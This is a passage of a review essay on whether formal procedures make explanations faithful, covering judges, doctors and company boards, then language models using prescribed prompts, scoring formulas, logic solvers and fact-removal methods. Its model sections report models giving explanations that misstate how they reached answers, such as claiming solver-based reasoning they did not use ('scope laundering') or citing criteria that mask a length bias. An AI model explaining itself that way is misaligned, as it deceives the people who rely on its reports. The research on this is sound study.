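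A procedure might shrink this gap by pushing every prison sentence towards the middle. Liu checked for this with a theft case in which some judges read that the thief had recently been in prison, which Chinese law treats as grounds for a longer sentence. The previous conviction added about a year whether judges decided at once, wrote first or waited. So writing and waiting seem to have weakened an improper influence without reducing the effect of a legally relevant conviction.

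These results don't show that the written reasons produced the verdicts. Waiting without writing anything worked about as well as writing. In a further experiment, Liu asked some judges to define a difficult legal term unrelated to their case, and they also made less impulsive decisions. Writing reasons may work in the same way, by slowing judges down or putting them in a more lawyerly frame of mind, in which case the content of the reasons might hardly matter.

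The instructions in the handbag case also make the text a poor explanation of the verdict. Judges had to write what might justify acquitting the woman and what might justify convicting her. This is a sensible way to make someone consider both sides, but readers can't tell from the arguments for both verdicts which of them decided the case. A better test of binding would be to give independent readers the reasons and ask them to predict the verdict. If judges who write first are guided by what they write, their verdicts should be easier to predict from their notes than the verdicts of judges who made similar notes and set them aside.

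Liu later studied the opposite arrangement, in which judges leave the writing to someone else, as many do with law clerks, and found that it reinforced their biases. It is also the clearest case of a procedure that changes only the written record, because whoever writes the reasons had no part in the decision. The same division of labour arises when a judge asks a language model to draft the judgment.

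### Decisions that "won't write"

Judges sometimes say that a result they had in mind "won't write", meaning that they changed it after failing to write a satisfactory opinion for it. If this happens often, a duty to give reasons rules out decisions people can't justify in the accepted form, as well as slowing them down.

*Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments on hard cases, in which a formal legal rule conflicts with fairness to the people involved. According to a summary of the research in *Judicial Decision Making*, judges who gave written justifications tended to follow the formal rule more and their sense of fairness less.

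The experiments measured people's decisions, so they don't directly measure bias or faithfulness. But they suggest how stating a reason could bind someone to it. Someone who was leaning towards fairness but writes "the rule requires this" may end up applying the rule, which makes the sentence true. Training may have had a similar effect on Hase and Potts's language models, which learned to report that they were deferring to a user.

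The duty to give reasons keeps judges from relying on fairness, because fairness is harder to put into a formal argument. This is an improvement if judges must follow the rule strictly, but if the law leaves room for fairness, the duty excludes a legitimate consideration.

The duty to give reasons also does not constrain judges when they can justify either result in writing. As the Chinese judges who disliked a landlord showed, the law often provides respectable grounds for both sides. In the case of the woman with the handbag, a judge who wants to convict can write that the robbery was already over when she gave chase, or, to acquit, that the robbers were still getting away with her property.

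### Instructions on how to read a rule

A procedure can also limit which considerations people may use. Katz (2026) asked people to interpret ambiguous rules in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*. In one case, participants had to decide whether leaving plastic dispensers of drinking water outdoors counted as littering. Some read that the water was for hikers, others that it was for drug smugglers. In another, an airline owed passengers compensation if "commencement of flight" was at least eight hours late. The plane had left the terminal 7 hours and 55 minutes late and taken off 8 hours and 2 minutes late. The passenger was described as either a patient man who had suffered real inconvenience or a habitual complainer.

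Katz randomly assigned participants to focus on the plain meaning of the text, on what the legislature would have intended, or on what would make the best policy. The table shows how many percentage points more often they sided with the sympathetic person than with the unsympathetic one.

| Instruction | 262 laypeople, four cases | 329 Israeli legal practitioners, two cases |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on the plain meaning | −1.5 | 8.6 |
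| Focus on the legislature's intention | 21.7 | 25.0 |
| Consider the best policy | 26.4 | 27.9 |

The practitioners' figures cover only the water and flight cases, because sympathy did not significantly affect practitioners in the other two. Among practitioners, the advantage of plain meaning over intention was only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis. But both groups show the same pattern, and these samples are much larger than Liu's.

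The plain-meaning instruction clearly reduced the bias. Katz found no sign that it did so by making the answers more obvious. People didn't rate the text as clearer than the legislature's presumed intention or the best policy, and differences in clarity didn't explain the result. Katz thinks people find it easier to ignore what is irrelevant when they have fewer things to consider.

The practitioners also briefly explained each decision after making it, which allows a rough estimate of how often they admitted that sympathy influenced them. In the water and flight cases, 31 of 658 explanations gave the sympathetic or unsympathetic details as a reason. Averaged over the three instructions, sympathy shifted at least 22% or so of these decisions, or roughly 140. If all 31 admissions came from people whom sympathy had swayed, about one in five of the swayed decisions came with an honest explanation.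 The true rate may be lower, since 22% is the smallest share of swayed decisions that could produce the observed difference in decisions.

On these figures, the plain-meaning instruction probably also made explanations more accurate, but only because it reduced the influence of sympathy, as people were no better at noticing or reporting it. If nearly everyone cites the text, that explanation leaves out sympathy in roughly a quarter of cases under the other two instructions and in about a tenth under the plain-meaning instruction.

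Katz's random assignment of methods matters because judges usually choose how to read a statute, and that choice can itself serve a preference. Katz cites a study by Brudney and Ditslear of 632 US Supreme Court decisions on workplace law, in which liberal and conservative justices each used language-based rules of interpretation to support results that matched their own politics. An instruction to read the text plainly is likely to help most when someone other than the judge gives it, before the judge has seen the parties.

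### Explicit weights in treatment choice

A procedure could make doctors state their cue weights in advance and calculate the result, instead of leaving analysts to estimate the weights. Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues tried this in a pilot study with 13 psychiatrists and 9 family doctors (*Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, 2026).

Each doctor chose an antidepressant for three fictional patients, using a different kind of computer support for each patient. All three kinds showed the same invented but realistic probabilities of remission, weight gain, sexual dysfunction and fatigue for five drugs. They differed in where the weights for these outcomes came from.

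| Version | Source of the weights | Usefulness (out of 5) | First choices that doctors changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | The doctor weighs the outcomes mentally | 3.27 | 5 of 19 |
| Expert weights | Three senior psychiatrists discussed each patient and agreed on weights | 3.41 | 3 of 19 |
| Doctor's own weights | The doctor sets a slider for each outcome | 4.18 | 6 of 18 |

With expert weights or sliders, the program multiplied each drug's value on each outcome by that outcome's weight, averaged the results and ranked the drugs. Doctors clearly preferred the sliders. Kleinerman and colleagues also call the sliders the most effective at prompting doctors to reconsider, but the difference between 6 changes out of 18 and 3 out of 19 could easily be chance.

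The pilot measured how useful the doctors found each version and how often they changed their minds, but it did not measure any of the three effects. The weights determined the ranking, but doctors could ignore the ranking when they prescribed. A simple test of binding would be to count how often doctors prescribed the drug their own sliders ranked first. If a doctor set the sliders carefully and then prescribed a different drug, the weights would be a precise but unfaithful account of the decision.

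The sliders also make it easy to work backwards from a preferred drug, because the ranking updates as the doctor moves them. One patient, Emma, has a predicted chance of remission of 46% on sertraline and 44% on venlafaxine, with a 25% and a 10% risk of sexual dysfunction, respectively. A simplified score might subtract a fraction of this risk from the chance of remission. If the fraction is 0.1, sertraline ranks first of the five drugs with 43.5 points, and venlafaxine gets 43. If it is 0.2, venlafaxine ranks first with 42, and sertraline gets 41. Few doctors could say whether 0.1 or 0.2 better describes what Emma cares about, so one who already wanted venlafaxine could adjust the slider until that drug ranked first without feeling dishonest.

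The pilot also incidentally tested self-report. After each patient, doctors were asked whether they had changed their initial choice, and the percentages imply that they said yes 33 times out of 66. The software had recorded a first choice in 56 of those cases, and the doctors changed it in only 14. Even if they had changed their minds in all ten remaining cases, at least nine of the yes answers would be wrong. Some doctors may have meant only that the program had influenced them, for instance by making them surer of their first choice, but the question was a factual one about something they had done a few minutes earlier.

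### Showing people their own weights

Another approach is to let people decide as usual and then show them the weights fitted to their decisions. The clinician with the score sheet might learn that, in her clinic, a patient's being a doctor counts as much as half a point of pain.

Psychologists have mostly studied such feedback as a way of improving accuracy. Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor (1989) reviewed this research in *Effects of Cognitive Feedback on Performance* and found that people's judgements improved when they learned how the cues were related to the right answer. Learning how much weight they themselves gave each cue seemed to add little. However, someone could learn a great deal about a bias from this feedback without becoming more accurate.

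Feedback would almost certainly make self-reports more accurate in a limited sense, since anyone can repeat a number they have just read. But those reports could become outdated if the feedback changes how people decide. Suppose a doctor believes that age has a weight of 0.1 in her diagnoses and learns that it has a weight of 0.6. If she then relies less on age, her next hundred diagnoses might show a weight of 0.3, and an honest report of 0.6 would be too high. A proper test would fit new weights after the feedback and compare them with new self-reports. It should also include a cue that the doctor isn't supposed to use.

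### Scoring the parts before judging the whole

The clinician's regard for a fellow doctor could raise all four of his scores, and not just the one for pain. Psychologists call this a halo effect: an overall impression colours judgements that should be separate. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, propose a procedure meant to prevent it, which they call the mediating assessments protocol. A company that is thinking of buying a competitor would use it like this:

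1. Before studying the deal, the directors list a handful of separate questions that should determine the decision, such as the competitor's finances, the quality of its managers and how well its products fit theirs. These are the mediating assessments.
2. Different people answer each question from the evidence and give it a score, without knowing the other scores.
3. Nobody discusses whether to buy until all the scores are in, unless someone finds a fact that rules out the deal. The directors then look at the whole set of scores and decide by judgement, not by a formula.

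The idea goes back to interviews that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers scored recruits on six traits, one at a time, and only then gave an overall impression. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman recalls that this impression predicted the recruits' later performance about as well as the sum of the six scores, and that both predicted it much better than the army's earlier unstructured interviews.

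Support for the protocol comes mainly from research on its parts, especially the finding that structured job interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones. This evidence concerns whether decisions are correct, and it doesn't show whether the protocol as a whole reduces a particular bias or whether directors who use it describe their reasons more accurately.

The final step lets the directors depart from the scores. They can turn down a deal with strong scores because they dislike the other company's chief executive, and then say that the product fit worried them. Deciding by formula would prevent this, and might sacrifice little accuracy. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, found that combining information about job applicants by formula predicted their performance better than experts'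 overall judgement of the same information. But a free final judgement lets the directors act on something important that none of their questions covered.

The scores are still useful for checking explanations because people wrote them down before anyone had a decision to defend. If product fit scored highest, the directors can't easily blame it afterwards. With enough decisions on record, an outsider could also test whether the scores explain the decisions or whether something else, such as a candidate's sex in hiring, predicts who gets rejected despite good scores.

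### Costs of deciding by the form

Every list of criteria leaves something out. Jack, another patient in the antidepressant pilot, has high blood pressure, which venlafaxine can make worse, but the program had no column for blood pressure. A doctor who wanted to rank venlafaxine lower for this reason would have to adjust something else, such as the weight on fatigue. Her decision would be sensible, but the recorded reason for it would be false. The plain-meaning instruction has a similar weakness. Katz gives the example of a rule against smoking inside a restaurant and a customer who smokes just outside, so that the smoke drifts in. People who may consider only the rule's wording have to ignore its obvious purpose.

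People also adjust scores to get the total they want. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) found systematic manipulation of scores just below the important pass marks on New York's high school exit exams. Schools graded their own students' exams at the time.

Adjusting scores to reach the threshold leaves a trace that sincere bias does not. If all 81 combinations of scores on the knee sheet were equally common, 19 patients in every 81 would have a total of 4, and 16 would have a total of 5. Suppose clinicians who want to treat someone raise half of the 4s to 5. About 10 patients would then have a 4 and 25 would have a 5, while every other total would be as common as before. A clinician who sincerely overrates the pain of fellow doctors would raise those patients' scores throughout the range, even far from the threshold. An excess of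 5s therefore suggests that clinicians scored with the total in mind, though it doesn't identify which of the 25 sheets are unfaithful. The clinic could make adjustment harder by having one person score the findings and another apply the threshold.

Looking for reasons can also lead to worse choices. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts (average correlation 0.55), while those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed much less (0.11). In a second study, students chose college courses. Those who analysed their reasons, and those who rated every feature of every course, made choices that matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

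Wilson and Schooler argue that people who analyse their reasons settle on whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then choose on that basis. If they are right, writing reasons first can make a decision depend too heavily on those reasons. When a student says she prefers a jam for its chunkiness, her explanation may be faithful because writing it changed what she preferred.

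Liu accepts that deliberation can harm choices about taste or beauty but considers this largely irrelevant to judges because their work is mostly analytical. That is reasonable for a question such as whether a debt is overdue. It is less convincing when a judge assesses a witness's honesty or a doctor senses that a patient looks ill, since both rely partly on impressions they may not be able to describe. Bias is also hardest to see in these judgements, so a court or hospital has to weigh the value of an impression nobody can explain against the risk that it is a prejudice.

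## Are explanations faithful when language models must follow explicit rules?

People who follow a formal procedure can depart from its steps, or choose a conclusion first and then fill in the steps to support it. Developers can hold a language model to a procedure more strictly by having ordinary software carry out some of the steps, though how much they leave to software varies widely.

| Method | What the model produces from the case | What software computes | What a reader can rely on |
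|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed steps | Notes, scores and a verdict | Nothing | Nothing for certain |
| Fixed formula | Claims or scores | The verdict | The verdict follows from the recorded scores |
| Logic and a solver | Facts and rules written as formulas | The conclusion | The conclusion follows from the recorded formulas |

In all three methods, the model still reads the case, so a bias in that reading can enter before any software takes over.

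### Prompts that prescribe the steps

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models follow prescribed steps to compare pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, both summaries were paraphrases with the same content, so the models had no good reason to prefer either one. They then padded one summary with redundant text to see whether the verdicts and explanations would shift in its favour. In another test, they gave the models false labels for who had written each summary, then revealed the true ones.

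With one prompt, the model had to give a verdict and a brief reason. With another, it had to judge accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. With a third, it had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations, and then score the summaries using only those notes.

| Prompt | Shift towards the padded summary (points) | Explanations whose wording fits the padding | Verdicts that changed when the true labels appeared |
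|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and reason | 4–11 | 30–55% | 76–85% |
| Criteria | 9–14 | 48–70% | 76–82% |
| Notes before scores | 0–2 | 15–26% | 5–22% |

Padding swayed the models more when they had criteria than when they had none. A criterion such as completeness may give a model an acceptable reason to cite for a preference that is really about length, much as people in hiring experiments cited whichever qualification their preferred candidate had.

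Writing notes first worked much better. This may be partly because the notes prompt led models to call 82 to 94% of unlabelled pairs a tie, which leaves less room for a cue to influence which answer wins. But models also called 71 to 84% of pairs a tie with the criteria prompt, and their verdicts still swung when the labels changed. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences may be noise.

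Even the best of these prompts does not guarantee a faithful explanation, because the model has access to the labels while it selects quotes, and no software checks that its scores follow from its notes.

Luo and colleagues describe two methods from 2023 meant to tie a model's answers more closely to its reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had a model split a question into smaller ones and answer each in a separate context, where less of the misleading material could reach it. Lyu and colleagues had a model write its reasoning as a computer program, which software then ran to get the answer. The answer therefore follows from the written reasoning, but a hidden cue can still influence which program the model writes.

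### Scores combined by a formula

Jansen and Pehlke (2025) describe a general version of the formula method in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*. Models propose options and criteria and rate each option, then software adds up the ratings, weighted by criterion. They call the boundary between the model's opaque reasoning and the transparent calculation the "explainability barrier", and want to move as many steps as possible to the transparent side.

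In this design, models can also help set the criteria, so they could pick ones that suit an option they already favour. Developers can prevent this by fixing the criteria and weights before the models see the case.

*MARS* (Choi, 2026) fixes the rules in advance for a system that looks for malware. A model reads technical evidence about a file and writes a list of claims, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5. Every category has a set weight. A severity of 3 multiplies that weight by 1, and a severity of 4 multiplies it by 1.25.

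Suppose the model claims that a file uses suspicious system functions (weight 2.2), might start automatically with the computer (2.0) and has a trusted signature (−1.5), all at severity 3. The total is 2.7, which counts as benign for GLM-5.2 because it is below 3.025. If some Russian text in the file leads the model to rate the system functions at severity 4, the total becomes 3.25 and the verdict changes to "suspicious". Like the record left by the clinician who overrated a fellow doctor's pain, the model's record shows exactly how the score led to the verdict, but not that the Russian text raised the score.

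Choi reran the formula on 9,456 stored sets of claims and reproduced every verdict, including those from two models that their provider had withdrawn. Chains of thought don't allow this kind of check. The models' claims were less stable than the formula. When three models processed the same files ten times, the verdict never changed in 116 of 177 combinations of model and file, compared with 132 when the models gave a verdict directly. Choi also didn't have experts check whether the claims were true.

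On 1,195 files, all six models were more accurate when they judged directly than when the formula set the verdict, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. The direct verdicts therefore probably drew on information that the claims left out or the formula weighed badly. A developer who kept the more accurate direct verdict and presented the claims as its explanation would lose the guarantee, because the claims would no longer determine the verdict.

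### A drug case in the solver

*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents L4L, a system for Chinese criminal law that uses a solver to decide which parts of a statute apply. A solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Language models first translate the statutes into formulas, which the developers test on real cases with known outcomes. For each new case, one model acting as prosecutor and another as defence lawyer separately extract the facts. Another model then turns those facts into formulas for the solver.

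In the developers' example, a man named Gong receives a message asking for 1,000 yuan worth of drugs. He takes the payment and, with an accomplice, hands over 10 grams of the drug MDMA. The relevant law, much simplified, has two clauses:

- Harsh: he sold drugs, and either the amount was over 20 grams or he was a ringleader.
- Mild: he sold drugs, the amount was 20 grams or less, and he was not a ringleader. The sentence is at most three years.

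The solver tries the harsh clause first. If the recorded facts are "sold drugs", "6 grams" and "not a ringleader", that clause cannot be true, so the solver tries the mild one, which fits the facts.

Both models recorded the weight of the drugs as 6 grams instead of 10. The error makes no difference here, but reading 25 grams as 15 would have changed which clause applied. The prosecution model also labelled Gong an organiser, while the defence model labelled him an intermediary, although the story only describes him taking the order and delivering the drugs with someone else.

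Now suppose the story mentions Gong's home region, which the model associates with drug gangs, and the model therefore records him as a ringleader, so the harsh clause applies. The solver's proof is valid and cites his role as a ringleader, but it can't mention the region because the formulas don't include it. The bias entered when the model turned "together with an accomplice" into a legal role.

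Missing facts cause a different problem. If nobody recorded whether Gong was a ringleader, the harsh clause could still apply, and a solver that checks only whether a clause could apply would select it. L4L fills such gaps with default values, so the outcome can depend partly on an assumption that nobody made about Gong specifically.

The solver fixes the clause and the range of sentences, but another model then chooses the sentence and writes the judgment, guided by similar past cases. In Gong's case, a model working without the solver suggested two years, while L4L suggested about one, which was closer to the real outcome. Both are within the three-year limit, so the proof can't explain why L4L suggested about one year rather than two.

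Tests of an earlier version, L4M, suggest the solver improves accuracy. The average error in sentence length was 17 months with the solver and 25 months without it. But when the researchers changed facts so that different provisions applied, L4M found 56% of the affected provisions, the same share as the model DeepSeek v3 alone. Chen and colleagues say this result depends on how accurately the language model extracts the facts.

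The same team's later system, LexGuard, makes the models link every extracted fact to a passage in the case. A reader could then compare "ringleader" with the sentence it was based on. This should expose invented facts, but it helps less when the passage is ambiguous and the model is biased toward one reading. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests LexGuard by changing legally irrelevant details, such as a defendant's gender or wealth, and reports that the system reduces the influence of these details. This test can reveal a biased reading of the facts that checking the proof can't detect.

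### Models that answer without using the logic

Translating a text into logic is hard, and a model may claim to have followed the logic when it hasn't. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) studied both problems using real confidentiality agreements. Five models had to decide whether a contract clause guaranteed a claim, contradicted it or did neither.

The solver counted a claim as guaranteed only if the clause and the denial of the claim could not both be true. For example, one clause let a company use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. By this strict standard, the clause doesn't guarantee that the company will use the information only for purposes "stated in the agreement", because the agreement might not state any.

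The researchers compared four ways of answering. Always choosing "left open" would score 48%.

| Model | Answers directly | Gets the translation instructions, but answers directly | Translates, then works out the answer itself | Translates, then the solver computes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 53% | 83% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 62% | 64% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 59% | 65% | 60% |
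| Qwen2.5-72B | 65% | 62% | 69% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 40% | 59% | 42% |

Every model scored higher when it worked out the answer itself than when it used the solver on its own translation. This is a warning sign, because someone who reasoned correctly from the translated formulas would always get the solver's answer, so any systematic advantage has to come from elsewhere, such as the original text or background knowledge. Some models' scores with the solver were low partly because their code didn't run, but all of Claude's code ran, and it still scored eight points higher without the solver.

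Wang and colleagues describe three kinds of failure:

- **Scope laundering.** The model presents an answer as the result of formal reasoning when the solver, given the same formulas, finds the question open. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen after excluding invalid inputs.
- **Implicit constraint blindness.** The model misses something the formulas imply and the solver finds. This was rarer, at 0.7% for GPT-OSS-120B and 4.4% for Claude.
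- **Program synthesis failure.** The model writes faulty code for the solver. After three attempts at repair, the code was still unusable in 6% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, 16% for Qwen, 24% for DeepSeek and 29% for Llama.

Scope laundering matters most for faithfulness. A mismatch with the solver could be a mistake in a hard calculation, but Claude's higher accuracy suggests that it often relied on the text instead. In that case, its answer would be right but its explanation of how it got there would be wrong. Developers can prevent this by running the solver and using its output, though doing so would have made all five models in this study less accurate.

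The solver's proof can also depend on assumptions that aren't in the contract. When one model translated a clause about returning documents into formulas, it added rules about permissions and about duties that continue after the agreement ends. A lawyer who reads the formulas can spot such additions, which is harder when the model doesn't write its assumptions down. Wang and colleagues propose showing lawyers the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle an open question, and letting them decide whether to accept it.

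In *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025) had models encode a health insurance contract as logic to decide whether it covered a claim. They found that giving the models a framework for the encoding produced promising results.

Software could apply a clinical guideline in the same way. A rule might send every patient over 60 with typical angina to a cardiologist. A model would read the notes and record the patient's age and type of pain, and the software would then apply the rule. If the model records "tightness on the stairs" as typical angina in men but as anxiety in women, the software will apply the rule correctly to the wrong facts. To find this bias, a hospital would have to change the patient's sex in the notes and see whether the recorded type of pain changed.

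### Removing what the explanation leaves out

Luo and colleagues take a different approach, which changes the decision to fit the explanation. Training a model to give better reports requires access to its weights, but their method works on any model:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A second model lists the pieces of information in the question and marks those that the explanation credits.
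3. The second model deletes everything else.
4. The first model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and the user sees only this answer and its explanation.

Nobody has to know which facts swayed the model. If an explanation doesn't credit an applicant's gender, the model decides again without knowing it.

The method worked very well on exam questions with a planted hint. Luo and colleagues measured the correlation between how much each piece of information affected the models' answers and how often the models credited it in their explanations. The method raised this correlation from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion raised it to only 0.48 and 0.57. But this was an easy test, because each prompt contained only a question and a hint, and the researchers picked cases where the hint changed the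 answer.

They also used 100 questions designed to bring out social stereotypes, such as whether a woman in a wheelchair or a blonde woman knew her material at a conference. On these questions, they compared removal with the older idea of splitting up the question.

| Model | Neither method | Splitting the question | Removal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
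| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The margins of error overlap, so these gains are uncertain. For the larger Qwen model, removal cut the number of uncredited influential facts from 12 to 6. Removal didn't reduce the number for the smaller model, which credited different facts each time it answered.

Removal can't correct an explanation that cites irrelevant facts, because it keeps whatever the explanation cites. It also relies on the second model to delete information completely. Deleting an applicant's gender achieves little if the file still mentions maternity leave. Removal can also discard useful information. If a model used a patient's age properly but didn't mention it in the explanation, it would have to diagnose him without it.

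More fundamentally, the method can delete the source of a bias without removing its effect. In the example of the two men with chest pain, neither explanation mentioned age, so the method would delete it. But it would keep only the worrying facts cited in the older man's explanation and only the reassuring ones cited in the younger man's. The model would probably reach the same two diagnoses again, because age would have determined which facts were left in the final question.

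### True reasons that don't help

Language models also explain decisions they didn't make, such as a benefits agency's software rejecting an application. The rules are then known exactly, so software can check the explanation against them. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) shows that an explanation can pass this check and still mislead.

In one example, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets exceed the $100,000 limit, and it owns a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualifies the family. Gemma 4 12B explains that the application failed because the assets were too high, which is true. If the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will be rejected again, this time because of the home.

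An explanation can be sound but incomplete. Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing only the facts it cites could reverse the decision. He tested 20 models on seven sets of rules, covering food assistance, student aid, public housing and access to computer systems. In six of the seven, when two or more separate reasons applied, fixing any single one almost never reversed the decision.

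The best commercial models gave recourse-valid explanations, meaning ones that would reverse the decision if acted on, for 92 to 99% of rejections with several reasons. Small open models did so for 23 to 70%. With four or more reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. Checking whether the cited reasons were true identified the explanations that would help no better than chance. Other language models did little better when asked whether the reasons were correct, and approved 84 to 89% of the explanations. The strongest of them was very good at spotting the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

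Asking 14 open models for every rule that blocked the request raised their success rates by 14 to 61 percentage points. Giving three of them a complete list of reasons, computed from the rules, brought their average success rate to 95%. Systems with a solver could also produce such a list, but L4L stops at the first clause that fits. If Gong had sold 30 grams and the system had also recorded him as a ringleader, disproving that he was a ringleader would not have helped him.

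Recourse validity is a generous standard because an explanation passes if any change to the cited facts would work, even one the explanation never suggests. When Arunkumar told three open models to say exactly what the person should change, following their advice as written would have worked only 17 to 21% of the time.

Sometimes no advice can help a rejected applicant. In the three benefits systems, between 45% and 86% of the possible rejections with several reasons rested on facts that the applicant couldn't reasonably change, such as citizenship. These percentages count every combination of facts equally, so they don't measure how often this happens to real applicants. Arunkumar did not measure whether the models tell such applicants that no change they could make would help.
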